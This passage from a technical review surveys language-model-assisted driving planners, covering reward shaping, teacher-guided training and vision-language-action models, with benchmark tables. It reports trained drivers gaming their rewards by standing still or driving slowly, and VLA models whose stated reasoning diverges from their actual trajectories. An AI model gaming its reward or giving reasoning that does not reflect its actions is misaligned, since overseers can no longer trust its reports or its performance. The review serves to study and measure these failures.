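The comparison with PDM-Closed has the same problem. On a second set of 24 scenarios, PDM-Closed scored only 7.6 in reactive traffic, far below the other planners, but Wang and colleagues had chosen those scenarios because PDM-Closed failed in them.

They also removed the phrases about relative position and direction in a test on ten of the 24 scenarios. The reactive score for GPT-4o with IDM fell from 31.9 to 18.6, compared with 6.8 for IDM alone. GPT-4o evidently reasons better when a program has already worked out who is in the car's way. In recorded traffic, however, IDM did best without a language model, at 68.9. One possible reason is that replayed cars do not adjust to an ego vehicle that drives more slowly than the human did.

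In these ten scenarios, GLM-4-Flash also sometimes produced output in the wrong format, which caused between 10% and 30% of the simulations to fail, depending on the planner and the traffic. A simple fallback to the planner's own speed would presumably have prevented this.

### Advice to learned planners

A learned planner can change lanes if its training data contains lane changes, so it relies less on the language model for missing manoeuvres. It also has no list of settings to adjust, and researchers have to train it to accept advice.

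Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving*, do this without putting the advice into words. Their system, AsyncDriver, gives the language model Llama2-13B a numerical encoding of the map and traffic, along with route instructions such as "Turn right in 29.7 meters". It takes the vector that the model computes for the last token, $h$, and passes it to GameFormer, a learned planner. In each of GameFormer's final layers, the scene features $s$ change as follows:

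$$s_{l+1}=g\cdot\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_h^{\top}}{\sqrt C}\right)V_h+\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_s^{\top}}{\sqrt C}\right)V_s$$

The last term is GameFormer's usual calculation. The layer matches the query $Q$ against the keys $K_s$ to find the relevant parts of the scene, and the values $V_s$ contain the information about those parts. $C$ is the size of the vectors. The first term applies the same calculation to the language model's vector. Because there is only one vector, its softmax weight is always 1, and the term reduces to $gV_h$.

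The number $g$ starts at zero, so GameFormer initially drives as it did before. Training increases the influence of the advice only as far as doing so reduces the training loss. After training, nothing limits the effect of a misleading vector.

AsyncDriver calls the language model at fixed intervals and reuses the model's last output vector between calls. On 279 scenarios where PDM-Closed did badly, it raised GameFormer's reactive score from 62.05 to 65.00 when it called the model at every step. Calling the model only once per scenario still raised the score by more than a point. That smaller gain seems to come from information about the route or the type of scene, since a single call can't respond to dangers that appear later.

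Chen and colleagues replaced Llama2 with a network that had no language training, and the best version scored 63.59. By this comparison, language training accounts for about half of the three-point gain. The detailed results also differ from what one would expect of better hazard awareness. AsyncDriver stayed on the road more often than GameFormer and made slightly more progress, but it avoided at-fault collisions in 85.1% of scenarios, compared with 86.0% for GameFormer.

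*Bird's-Eye-View Informed Reasoning Driver*, or BIRDriver (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that gives the planner key points a person can inspect. At each planning step, the vision-language model Qwen2.5VL-3B receives a top-down drawing of the scene and outputs up to three points, each with a distance ahead, a distance to the side and a heading. The last point is where the trajectory should end. The others describe its shape and have no times attached, so PLUTO, a learned planner, still works out the speed and the exact path.

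A program extracts training points from a human driver's trajectory by drawing a straight line between its ends and finding the point on the trajectory furthest from that line. If the distance exceeds a tolerance, the program keeps the point and repeats the process on the sections before and after it. Only the end point remains if the driver went straight, but going round an obstacle also leaves points that mark the detour.

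Qwen still has to write coordinates, the task that caused trouble in GPT-Driver. BIRDriver's training gives more weight to the leading digits. If every character of "23.17" is a token, the weights are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, so a mistake in the tens digit counts nine times as much as one in the hundredths. As in GPT-Driver, the loss still doesn't measure the distance between the predicted and correct coordinates. The weighting reduced the average error from 4.22 to 3.76 metres along the road and from 1.19 to 1.08 metres to the side.

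A sideways error of a metre is too large for a path that the car must follow exactly. When Wang and colleagues trained PLUTO to use the human points, they therefore added random errors of about this size to them, so that it would learn to treat the points as approximate.

| Test | PLUTO alone | With key points |
|---|---|---|
| Test14-random, recorded traffic | 91.87 | 91.46 |
| Test14-random, reactive traffic | 90.03 | 91.26 |
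| Test14-hard, recorded traffic | 80.03 | 80.56 |
| Test14-hard, reactive traffic | 76.92 | 80.33 |
| InterPlan, reactive traffic | 48.92 | 55.29 |

The gain is largest on InterPlan, whose scenarios are rare in PLUTO's training data. In one of them, a stalled vehicle blocks the lane while traffic approaches from the other direction. Qwen first placed a point behind the stalled vehicle, then points for a detour once the oncoming car had passed. Without Qwen, PLUTO stopped and never got past the stalled vehicle.

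This is some of the best evidence in the group for useful commonsense, since waiting and then overtaking requires a judgement about what the vehicle ahead is doing. However, BIRDriver also gives PLUTO the end point of its previous plan, which makes its decisions more consistent. Wang and colleagues did not test that addition alone, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of commonsense.

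Badly chosen advice can make a planner perform much worse. With a different vision-language model, BIRDriver scored 53.81 on InterPlan, but when the model supplied only the end point, the score fell to 34.72, well below PLUTO's score without advice.

*Driving with Advice* uses a simpler message. A small vision-language model chooses one of five directions and one of four speed actions, for example "straight" and "stop". A planner then turns random noise into a trajectory step by step, guided by camera images, laser scans and the model's choices. The planner receives these choices for every scene, without a trigger.

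The vision-language model first learns from answers that a much larger model wrote about driving scenes. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of 1 when both parts of its action match what the human driver did, and 0 otherwise. The planner is trained separately with reinforcement learning, with rewards for following the advice, avoiding collisions and driving smoothly.

Wang and colleagues raised the NAVSIM score from 88.1 to 91.5 by adding the action choice and the planner's reinforcement learning. They did not report results for the planner without a language model or for either addition alone. The advice probably contributes to the gain, because the same additions raised the score only from 87.5 to 88.7 with a language model one-sixth the size.

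As in GPT-Driver, the written explanation is weak evidence of how the system decides. In one published example, the model's written recommendation is to maintain the current speed, but its selected action is "decelerate". The planner receives only the selected action.

BIRDriver's drawing and AsyncDriver's encoding can omit things a camera would show, such as debris from an accident. To address this, *VLMPlanner* (2025) gives a vision-language model the original camera images while a learned planner drives in real time.

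### When the advice is wrong

The systems differ in how much damage a bad answer can do. The last column gives the change from the base planner in each system's main tests. The tests use different scenarios, so the size of the gains does not show which design is best.

| System | What limits bad advice during driving | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Assist, new settings | PDM-Closed simulates and scores the result | +0.4 to +0.5 |
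| LLM-Assist, new trajectory | Called only when PDM-Closed scores badly | −2.4 to −1.5 |
| LiloDriver | Stored settings only, and PDM-Closed scores the candidates | +0.5 to +7.0 |
| DualAD | The advice cannot raise the speed | −3.2 to +17.6 |
| AsyncDriver | No separate check | +3.0 |
| BIRDriver | PLUTO has learned to allow for errors | −0.4 to +6.4 |
| Driving with Advice | No separate check | +3.4, including reinforcement learning |

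None of these limits guarantees that the system will do at least as well as its base planner. DualAD comes close to a guarantee about speed, but an unnecessary stop can block a junction, and slowing down is the wrong response to some dangers.

PDM-Closed's scorer offers the most direct protection against bad advice from the language model. In one example from LLM-Assist, every candidate had a predicted score of zero, meaning a collision was possible. GPT-3 responded by limiting braking to 1.5 m/s² and switching off the emergency brake, with the stated aim of avoiding sudden stops. The program simulated the result, rejected it as inadequate and queried GPT-3 again. The car eventually completed its turn slowly and without a collision.

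But the scorer, like the planner, does not account for road users who have not yet appeared. Suppose a ball rolls into the road and a child may follow. PDM-Closed predicts only the ball's movement, so its best candidate may score well, in which case LLM-Assist will not call GPT-3. Even if it did, the scoring would not include the possible child, so a faster candidate might score higher than the cautious one. The check works best against advice that is wrong about visible geometry, and it can reject advice about things that have not happened yet.

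DualAD would act on a warning about the child, whether true or false, because the planner isn't used to check whether slowing down is worthwhile. LanguageMPC had a similar problem, because weights that limited the effect of bad advice also limited the effect of good advice.

A learned planner can use the scorer too. AsyncDriver's score rose from 65.00 to 67.48 when Chen and colleagues added PDM-Closed's scorer, and the share of scenarios without an at-fault collision rose from 85.1% to 87.6%. The scorer added almost as many points as the language model had, and it reversed the small increase in collisions.

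## Using the language model only while the planner is built or trained

Some researchers use the language model only during development and install a small planner in the car that has learned from it. One reason is delay. Pang, Wang and Li (2024), in *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making*, measured 3.72 seconds per decision for GPT-4o and 0.01 seconds for the network that GPT-4o had helped to train. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, put the usual delay of a vision-language model at 0.5 to 2 seconds, while a car needs a new command every 0.02 to 0.1 seconds. (Distilling a GPT-Driver-style planner shortens the delay but leaves a language model in the car.)

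Language models also give inconsistent answers. During training, a bad answer makes the planner somewhat worse, and developers have a chance to notice before anyone rides in the car. A small, fixed planner also uses little enough computation that developers can run it through thousands of simulated tests.

### Scores added to the reward

Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, trained a DQN in highway-env with help from two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. The DQN receives four numbers (the car's speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes) and picks one of the five usual meta-actions. After each action in training, a program gives the language model the action, along with the speed and the current lane's time to collision before and after it. The model replies with a score from 0 to 10. Dividing the score by 10 gives $\ell_t$, which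 the program adds to the simulator's own reward $R_t$:

$$r_t = R_t+\lambda\,\ell_t$$

$R_t$ also lies between 0 and 1, rises with speed and falls after a collision. Anvar and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. After training, the DQN drives without the language model.

Suppose driving fast earns 0.8 per step from the simulator and driving slowly earns 0.5. If the language model is biased towards caution, it might score the fast action 5 and the slow one 9. Dividing these scores by ten and adding them to the simulator's rewards gives totals of 1.3 and 1.4, so the DQN learns to drive slowly, although the simulator's own reward is higher for driving fast.

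Adding the language model's score to the reward can change which behavior has the highest return, even when the score is the same for every action. Suppose driving fast earns 0.8 per step but carries a 1% risk per step of a crash that ends the run, while driving slowly earns 0.5 per step with no such risk. With a discount factor of 0.98 and no other crash penalty, the expected returns are 0.8 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.99), or 26.8, for driving fast and 0.5 / (1 − 0.98), or 25, for driving slowly. Adding 0.5 to every step changes them to 43.6 and 50. Driving slowly now has the higher return because the slow driver collects the bonus for longer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of this problem with repeated bonuses in tasks that can end early.

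A known remedy is to rate situations instead of actions. If $\Phi(s)$ is the rating of state $s$, the program adds only the discounted change in rating:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a long drive, the intermediate ratings cancel and leave only the rating of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. This kind of shaping therefore leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a 1999 theorem that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to language models, but notes that poor ratings can still slow learning without limit. Because the optimal policies stay the same, this method also cannot add to the goal anything important that the original reward omits, such as courtesy to a merging driver.

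Anvar and colleagues did not use this remedy. They compared the formula above, which they call dense, with two variants. The averaged variant is $0.5R_t+0.5\ell_t$. The centred variant is $R_t+(\ell_t-0.5)$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. These are the results on the ordinary highway after 50,000 training steps:

| Reward | Runs without a collision | Average speed | Lane changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
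| Simulator only | 89% | 26.8 m/s | 4.5 |
| Dense, Qwen3 | 91% | 23.2 m/s | 2.1 |
| Dense, Gemma3 | 95% | 22.3 m/s | 2.5 |
| Averaged, Qwen3 | 57% | 27.8 m/s | 7.8 |
| Averaged, Gemma3 | 99% | 22.6 m/s | 1.2 |
| Centred, Qwen3 | 80% | 27.0 m/s | 8.2 |
| Centred, Gemma3 | 97% | 22.2 m/s | 0.7 |

The hybrids mostly bought safety with speed. Across three road types, two training lengths, two language models and three formulas, none of the 36 results beat the corresponding DQN without a language model on both success and speed. The prompt asked for about 30 m/s when safe, yet Gemma3's scores produced drivers close to the 20 m/s minimum. (Both models were slower still when they chose the actions themselves.)

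Even the gain in safety may be partly an artefact. Anvar and colleagues point out that other cars pull ahead of a slow car, leaving it less traffic to hit. Fu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agent had exploited the same weakness without a language model.

The differences between the three formulas probably mean little. The centred reward runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so rescaling it to between 0 and 1 gives $(R_t+\ell_t)/2$, which is the averaged reward. The dense reward is twice that, so all three have the same best policy. The gap between Qwen3's 57% and 80% therefore looks more like chance in training than an effect of the formula, especially since each result seems to come from a single trained network. The language models differed more consistently, with Gemma3's drivers slower than Qwen3's in 17 of 18 comparisons.

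Rewards based on images can make the car even more cautious. Huang and colleagues tested several rewards that use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase. With four of them, the trained car covered less than five metres per test route on average and never reached its destination. A car that stands still rarely collides, so it can keep earning a good safety score.

Huang and colleagues compute their own reward by comparing an overhead image with two opposite descriptions, one of a clear road and one of a collision. When a small detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B uses three successive camera frames to describe the risk, and this description becomes part of the comparison. The reward also includes the vehicle's state. After training, the driving network runs without any of these models.

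This network completed 57% of the test routes, compared with 40% when trained with the same group's earlier reward, which lacked the risk descriptions. Its average collision speed was 1.8 km/h instead of 10.1 km/h. Training with a hand-written reward gave 50% completion, but collisions averaged 16 km/h. With ten routes and three trained networks per method, the difference between 57% and 50% is only two drives out of 30, so the lower collision speed is the more convincing gain.

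### Revising the reward formula

A language model can also rewrite the reward between training runs, which needs far fewer calls. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 summaries of how a network steered through bends in CARLA. GPT-5.2 proposed new reward terms and weights, a person checked them, and the network trained again.

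The first revision added penalties for abrupt steering and for straying from the lane centre, and gave progress a weight of only 0.25. The penalties outweighed everything else, and the network stopped completing its drives. GPT-5.2 identified the problem from the next summary, limited the penalties and raised the weight on progress to 0.80. In a third revision, it made the reward for progress depend on how well the car followed the bend.

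At the end of training, the median run included 160 steps in bends, up from 113 with the original reward and 99 after the first revision. The median lane error fell from 0.078 to 0.063. The process reversed the drop caused by its first revision, but Azarafza and colleagues did not compare it with an engineer or an automatic search adjusting the same weights.

### A teacher that sometimes takes over

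A score measures how good the learner's action was but doesn't identify a better one. In Pang and colleagues' LGDRL system, GPT-4o recommends an action at every training step. The learner drives on a four-lane road with 30 other cars in the highway-env simulator. The ego vehicle starts in the leftmost lane and has 20 seconds to reach a point 500 metres ahead in the rightmost lane.

GPT-4o's recommendations enter training in two ways. The first is a limit on how far the learner's policy $\pi$ may differ from the teacher's policy $\pi^e$:

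$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[D_{JS}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^e)\big]\le 0.1$$

$D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two policies give every action the same probability and 1 when they have no action in common. If the teacher is certain of one action, the limit of 0.1 allows the learner to give that action a probability as low as about 81%. Training enforces the limit with an adjustable penalty, which grows while the average divergence is above 0.1 and shrinks while it is below. The learner can therefore depart from the teacher where doing so increases the reward enough.

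The second is intervention, where GPT-4o's action replaces any action the learner chooses that leaves too little time to collision. This happens only in randomly selected training runs, so in the others the learner experiences the consequences of its own choices.

Pang and colleagues then tested each network 50 times without GPT-4o:

| Training method | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
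| LGDRL | 90% | 10% |
| Imitation of the teacher added to the learner's loss | 58% | 38% |
| Demonstrations collected beforehand | 52% | 24% |
| Penalty whenever the teacher intervenes | 38% | 24% |
| No teacher | 8% | 26% |
| LGDRL, with intervention allowed in every run | 44% | 56% |

In the last row, constant intervention gave higher rewards during training but more than five times as many collisions afterwards. The learner had seldom experienced the consequences of its own mistakes, a problem similar to covariate shift in imitation planners.

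The 8% for the network without a teacher may exaggerate the gain, because all the methods had only 500 training runs, evidently too few for plain reinforcement learning to master the task. Guidance clearly made learning faster, but the experiment doesn't show that it had to come from a language model. A teacher using IDM and the MOBIL lane-change rule would have tested that and needed almost no compute.

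### Writing the planner as code

The finished planner can be a decision tree, a series of if–then tests ending in an action, instead of a neural network. In *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini writes the tree as a Python function, working in three roles. The Planner describes driving tactics in words, and the Coder turns them into a function that takes in the traffic state and returns a meta-action. The simulator then runs the function. After a crash, the Summarizer receives the cars' recent movements and decides whether the tactic or the code was at fault, and the Planner or the Coder then revises its work.

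One published tactic is a function for when the car ahead is too close and the gap is closing fast. It checks for space in the left lane, then the right, and slows the car if neither is safe. An engineer can read or edit this function, and might write something similar for a classical planner.

Zeng and colleagues compared the result with DiLu, also using o3-mini, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. They measured the average time each drove safely in 20 highway-env scenarios:

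| Traffic | PPO | DiLu | ADRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, density 2 | 10.9 s | 23.0 s | 25.2 s |
| 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 8.6 s | 16.0 s | 16.8 s |
| 6 lanes, density 3 | 5.5 s | 10.1 s | 13.6 s |

ADRD's function took less than a millionth of a second per decision, while DiLu took 12 to 14 seconds. ADRD drove safely for only slightly longer than DiLu except in the densest traffic, but matching DiLu while deciding so much faster is already useful. Zeng and colleagues did not report how fast the cars drove, so more cautious driving could again explain part of ADRD's advantage.

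The code also becomes harder to inspect as traffic gets denser. With prompts for aggressive driving, raising the density from 0.75 to 1.25 increased the tree's depth from 10 to 34 levels. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) uses a language model to evolve control programs, which were easier to interpret than neural networks but earned a lower average reward.

Azarafza and colleagues used Claude to write individual rules instead of a whole planner. It produced more than a thousand, of which about 100 could run in CARLA. One slows the car in heavy rain, and another slows it where crossing traffic is out of sight, which PDM-Closed's scorer does not account for. The published results cover only the steering rewards, so they don't measure how much these rules help.

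### Training the inside of a driving network

In an end-to-end network, language can also shape the internal features from which the trajectory comes. In 2026, researchers applied this to GenAD, a camera-based network, using the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. During training, the language model works through four questions about each scene: what objects are present, how they are moving, what is dangerous and what the car should do. A program takes the model's internal vector $h_k$ at the end of answer $k$ and adds it to the features $q$ in the matching part of the driving network:

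$$q' = q+W_k h_k$$

A learned matrix $W_k$ converts the vector to the right size. The answer about objects goes to object detection, the answer about motion goes to motion prediction, and the last two answers go to planning the ego vehicle's path. The driving loss passes through these altered features, so it changes the weights around them. After training, the network runs without the language model and the added vectors, but it keeps some extra modules that reduce its speed from 13.2 to 11.0 frames per second.

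On nuScenes, the average collision rate fell from 0.190% to 0.131%, while the distance error barely changed (0.520 and 0.517 metres). The collision rate was 0.175% with the extra modules but no language training, and 0.144% when the four answers were combined into one. Most of the reduction came with the language training, and keeping the answers separate added a little. But the total reduction amounts to about three scenes in 5,000, and the test was open-loop.

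### What the finished planner cannot do

Once the language model is removed, the planner can apply the model's knowledge only to details that its own inputs can express. Anvar and colleagues' DQN receives a speed and three time-to-collision values, while Pang and colleagues' network receives the positions, speeds and headings of vehicles. Neither could distinguish Fu and colleagues' pickup truck carrying traffic cones from any other truck, however well a language model had explained the difference during training. A language model running in the car would also need information about the cones, but a developer could add it to the model's text description without retraining anything.

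Even with richer inputs, the planner must have learned the right response in advance. If a situation calls for reasoning that its training did not cover, the planner can only apply the nearest pattern it has learned. Engineers can at least correct ADRD's code by hand afterwards, but the code cannot generate a new rule during the drive.

Huang and colleagues' results show that performance can fall sharply in new towns even without unusual events. Their language-trained network completed 57% of test routes in the simulated town where it was trained, but an average of only 5.8% in four other towns. A network trained with a hand-written reward for smooth driving completed 14.3% in those four towns. The language-trained network still collided at lower speeds, 4.9 km/h compared with 10.8, so some of its caution carried over even though it rarely reached its destination.

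## Camera-based models that reason and plan together

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and text, and outputs driving actions or a trajectory. Its language model runs in the car, whereas some other planners use one only in training. During 2025 and 2026, much of the research that had begun with systems such as DiLu and GPT-Driver shifted to VLAs.

The images replace the text description that a program used to write, so a police officer's gesture can reach the model without anyone having planned for it. But images take up a lot of a model's input. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory*, calculate that four cameras taking ten images a second, at 200 tokens per image, produce 3,200 tokens in 0.4 seconds and 32,000 in four seconds. They therefore have their model write short notes about important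 objects and read them again later, for example to remember which car reached an all-way stop first. (Not every recent system has switched to images. LAD, for one, reads structured map data.)

VLAs also differ in how they produce the trajectory. Some still write coordinates as text, as GPT-Driver did. AutoVLA chooses from a fixed list of short movements, each with its own token. Others, including the NVIDIA model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), use a separate decoder. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes how the NVIDIA model's language component first writes one sentence giving a manoeuvre and its cause, such as moving slightly left because a stopped truck blocks the right side. The decoder then turns random noise into a continuous trajectory, guided by the language model's internal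 state. The sentence can influence the decoder, but the design doesn't guarantee that the trajectory will match it.

### One token for a whole manoeuvre

In *AnchorVLA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to link the two stages more closely. Their language model chooses a complete movement with a single token, and a small network then adjusts the details.

Before training, a program sorts recorded trajectories into 100 groups and keeps the average of each group as an "anchor". One anchor might be a gentle stop and another a left turn. The language model's vocabulary gains one new token for each anchor.

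While driving, a vision encoder converts the front-camera image into vectors. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters reads these vectors along with a prompt and the next points on the route. It writes its reasoning, then gives every anchor a probability. The system keeps the six most probable anchors, and the final trajectory $\tau$ is one of these anchors $a_k$ plus a correction $r_k$:

$$\tau = a_k + r_k$$

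The network that supplies the correction uses flow matching, which starts from random noise $\epsilon$ and moves it towards the right answer. In training, the network sees points on the straight line between the two and learns the velocity along it:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,\epsilon+t\,r_k,\qquad \text{velocity}=r_k-\epsilon$$

Suppose one waypoint needs a correction of +0.4 metres and the noise starts at −0.6. The velocity is 1.0, so two steps of half a unit each move the value to −0.1 and then to 0.4. The network corrects all six anchors this way and gives each a confidence score, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The implementation does this separately for the shape of the path over the next 20 metres and the speed over the next 2.5 seconds.

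Unlike GPT-Driver's training loss, AnchorVLA's takes distance into account. Liu and colleagues measure the average distance $d_n$ from the recorded trajectory to each of the nearest anchors, and set the target probabilities by

$$q_n=\frac{e^{-d_n/\gamma}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma$ = 1 metre and anchors 0.5, 1 and 2 metres away, the targets are 55%, 33% and 12%. Training therefore penalises the model only slightly for choosing an anchor that is nearly right.

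Liu and colleagues compared ways of producing the trajectory by keeping the same vision and language model and changing only its output. The times they report exclude the written reasoning.

| Output | Time | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decoder (SimLingo) | 38 ms | 67.3% |
| Coordinates as tokens | 361 ms | 73.2% |
| Anchor token and correction | 74 ms | 77.3% |

The success rate is higher when the language model chooses the anchor. It was 70.9% when the correction network received all 100 anchors with none selected, 73.8% when an added classifier chose the anchor from the language model's features, and 77.3% when the language model chose it as its next token. None of these comparisons removes the written reasoning, so they show that the language model chooses movements well, but not that it does so by reasoning in words.

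### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

VLAs usually start from a model pretrained on images and text from the internet. Developers often train it first on questions and answers about traffic scenes, then on recorded drives to reproduce the driver's trajectory. A larger model typically writes the reasoning that accompanies each recording. AnchorVLA's training ends with imitation, but many other VLAs are then trained further with reinforcement learning.

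The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers for the same scene, a program scores each one, and training makes the better answers more likely. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward compared with the group's:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four answers score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. The reward is often the trajectory's NAVSIM score, so a model may be trained and tested with the same formula.

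In standard GRPO, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the trajectory scores well, training also reinforces the reasoning before it, even if that reasoning was false or had no effect on the plan. Yan and colleagues instead credit a trajectory only for the current step, and credit each of their model's notes for the driving and question-answering that follow it. Because realistic simulation is expensive, the camera images still come from a recording and don't change with the model's actions.

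*PixelPilot* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also rewards intermediate steps. Its model first outputs boxes around the objects it detects, then reasons about them, chooses a meta-action and marks its path as points in the image. The boxes, the meta-action and the path each earn a reward, but the free-form reasoning doesn't.

Planning in the image makes it harder for the model to rely on the speed reading, because a speed in metres per second does not translate directly into pixels. A program then converts the points to road positions by extending a line from the camera through each pixel to the ground. For a level camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,250 pixels, a point 125 pixels below the horizon is 15 metres away. A point 25 pixels below the horizon is 75 metres away, and at that distance a one-pixel error shifts the waypoint by about three metres.

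On nuScenes, Tang and colleagues removed either the images or the information about the car's own motion:

| Average distance error | Images only | Own motion only |
|---|---|---|
| OmniDrive | 1.98 m | 0.36 m |
| Impromptu-VLA | 2.39 m | 0.36 m |
| PixelPilot | 0.71 m | 0.90 m |

The first two VLAs can plan almost as well without camera images, a weakness that Li and colleagues found in camera-based planners in 2023. PixelPilot plans better with images alone than with data on the car's motion alone, although its error with both was 0.30 metres, the same as Impromptu-VLA's.

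### Scores with and without language

Bench2Drive's success rate is the share of routes that a car completes in time and without a traffic violation. Its driving score gives partial credit for unfinished routes and deducts points for violations, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues reported the highest success rate of any model in their comparison. These are their figures for planners that learned from the same expert, PDM-Lite:

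| Planner | Language model | Driving score | Success rate | Overtaking | Giving way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnchorVLA | Yes | 89.9 | 77.3% | 81% | 50% |
| BridgeDrive | No | 88.0 | 75.0% | 67% | 50% |
| LinkVLA | Yes | 91.0 | 74.6% | 80% | 50% |
| SimLingo | Yes | 85.1 | 67.3% | 69% | 50% |
| TransFuser++ | No | 84.2 | 67.3% | 58% | 40% |
| DiffusionDrive | No | 80.8 | 58.2% | 27% | 50% |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 78.8 | 57.7% | – | – |

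AnchorVLA succeeded on about five more of the 220 routes than BridgeDrive. Planners with and without a language model are mixed throughout the table, and SimLingo and TransFuser++ have the same success rate. PixelPilot, trained on Bench2Drive's own data, reached 58.9%.

The language models do have an advantage in overtaking, where a planner has to decide whether the vehicle ahead will move again. But they have none in giving way, which was one of the main examples of driving commonsense in 2023. (That category seems to contain few routes, since every score is a multiple of ten.)

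PDM-Lite is a rule-based planner that drives with exact data from the simulator, so the best systems on this test are learning to imitate a classical planner from sensor data. Commonsense from the internet may help them interpret a scene, but the manoeuvres they copy come from hand-written rules.

Bench2Drive also reports comfort scores, but they are misleading. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that, across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. VAD, for example, has the highest comfort score in Liu and colleagues' full comparison but completes only 15% of the routes. The corrected measure in *Comfortably Stuck* reduced the correlation to 0.06.

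On the first version of NAVSIM, the leading planners are even closer together. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving*, reported a score of 94.9 for iDriveVLA in September 2026:

| Driver | Language model | Score | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iDriveVLA | Yes | 94.9 | 98.9 | 92.9 |
| ChainFlow-VLA | Yes | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.9 |
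| Human | – | 94.8 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| TOAD | No | 94.7 | 99.0 | 91.8 |
| DrivoR | No | 93.7 | 99.0 | 90.0 |
| PDM-Closed | No | 89.1 | 94.6 | 99.9 |

iDriveVLA scored above the human drivers because it made more progress, although it caused collisions and they did not. That is a good result by NAVSIM's formula, but few passengers would call it better driving.

The language part of iDriveVLA works somewhat like LanguageMPC. DrivoR, a planner without a language model, generates the candidate trajectories, and a learned scorer rates each one for safety, progress, comfort and other criteria. A vision-language model uses the front-camera image to adjust the weights of these criteria to suit the scene. Trained only on NAVSIM data, the system scored 94.2 without this reweighting and 94.4 with it. The rest of the improvement over DrivoR came from better scoring, further training of the candidate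 generator, and 134,000 simulated training scenes.

He and colleagues also calculated that DrivoR would score 99.2 instead of 93.7 if it always picked its best candidate. A good trajectory is therefore usually available, and the difficulty is recognizing it. Commonsense recovered only a small part of the difference here, although choosing between plausible manoeuvres is where one would expect it to help.

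Results on the second version of NAVSIM are harder to compare because researchers have used different versions of the scoring code. iDriveVLA scored 87.4 with the original code. *VITAL* (2026), which builds on a video-prediction network, reports 90.7 with a corrected version. *GeoVLDrive* (2026), a vision-language planner from November, was trained without reinforcement learning and reports 90.9, the highest of these recent results. *OSWAM* (2026), another video-based planner, scored 90.3, the same as the human drivers in its comparison. *PhysWAM* (2026) also scored 90.3.

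These scores don't show that planners drive as well as people. *VITAL*'s planner scored only 38.5 on navhard, a harder set of scenes in which the other traffic reacts, without retraining for that test.

### Whether the plan follows the reasoning

If the written reasoning guides the car, changing its content should change the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues tested this on AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text and had the model produce a new trajectory from the same images. Some edits reversed the stated decision, others replaced it with one from another scene, and others deleted the text or filled it with meaningless tokens.

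A model might react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore also tested a paraphrase of the original text and subtracted its effect:

$$\Delta = d(\text{edited},\text{original})-d(\text{paraphrased},\text{original})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two trajectories. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the change in meaning accounts for 0.2 metres. In all four models, changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras.

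*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a more extreme test, which inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The trajectories were nearly identical as long as the model had either the images or the car's recent motion. The text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5 in any condition. It slightly influenced a second model, OpenREAD, but only without images.

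Some of this may be correct behavior, since a model should ignore text that describes a clear road when the camera shows a pedestrian. A model that resists false reasoning may therefore still use true reasoning. To find out, we need to test whether models follow the reasoning they wrote themselves.

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared the steering and acceleration stated in each model's reasoning with the trajectory it then produced. They used 1,000 unusual driving scenarios they had collected, including accidents, roadworks and bad weather. The trajectory omitted at least one stated action in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. Alpamayo 2 planned best of all the models, but its trajectories included every stated action in only 14% of scenarios, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose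 model.

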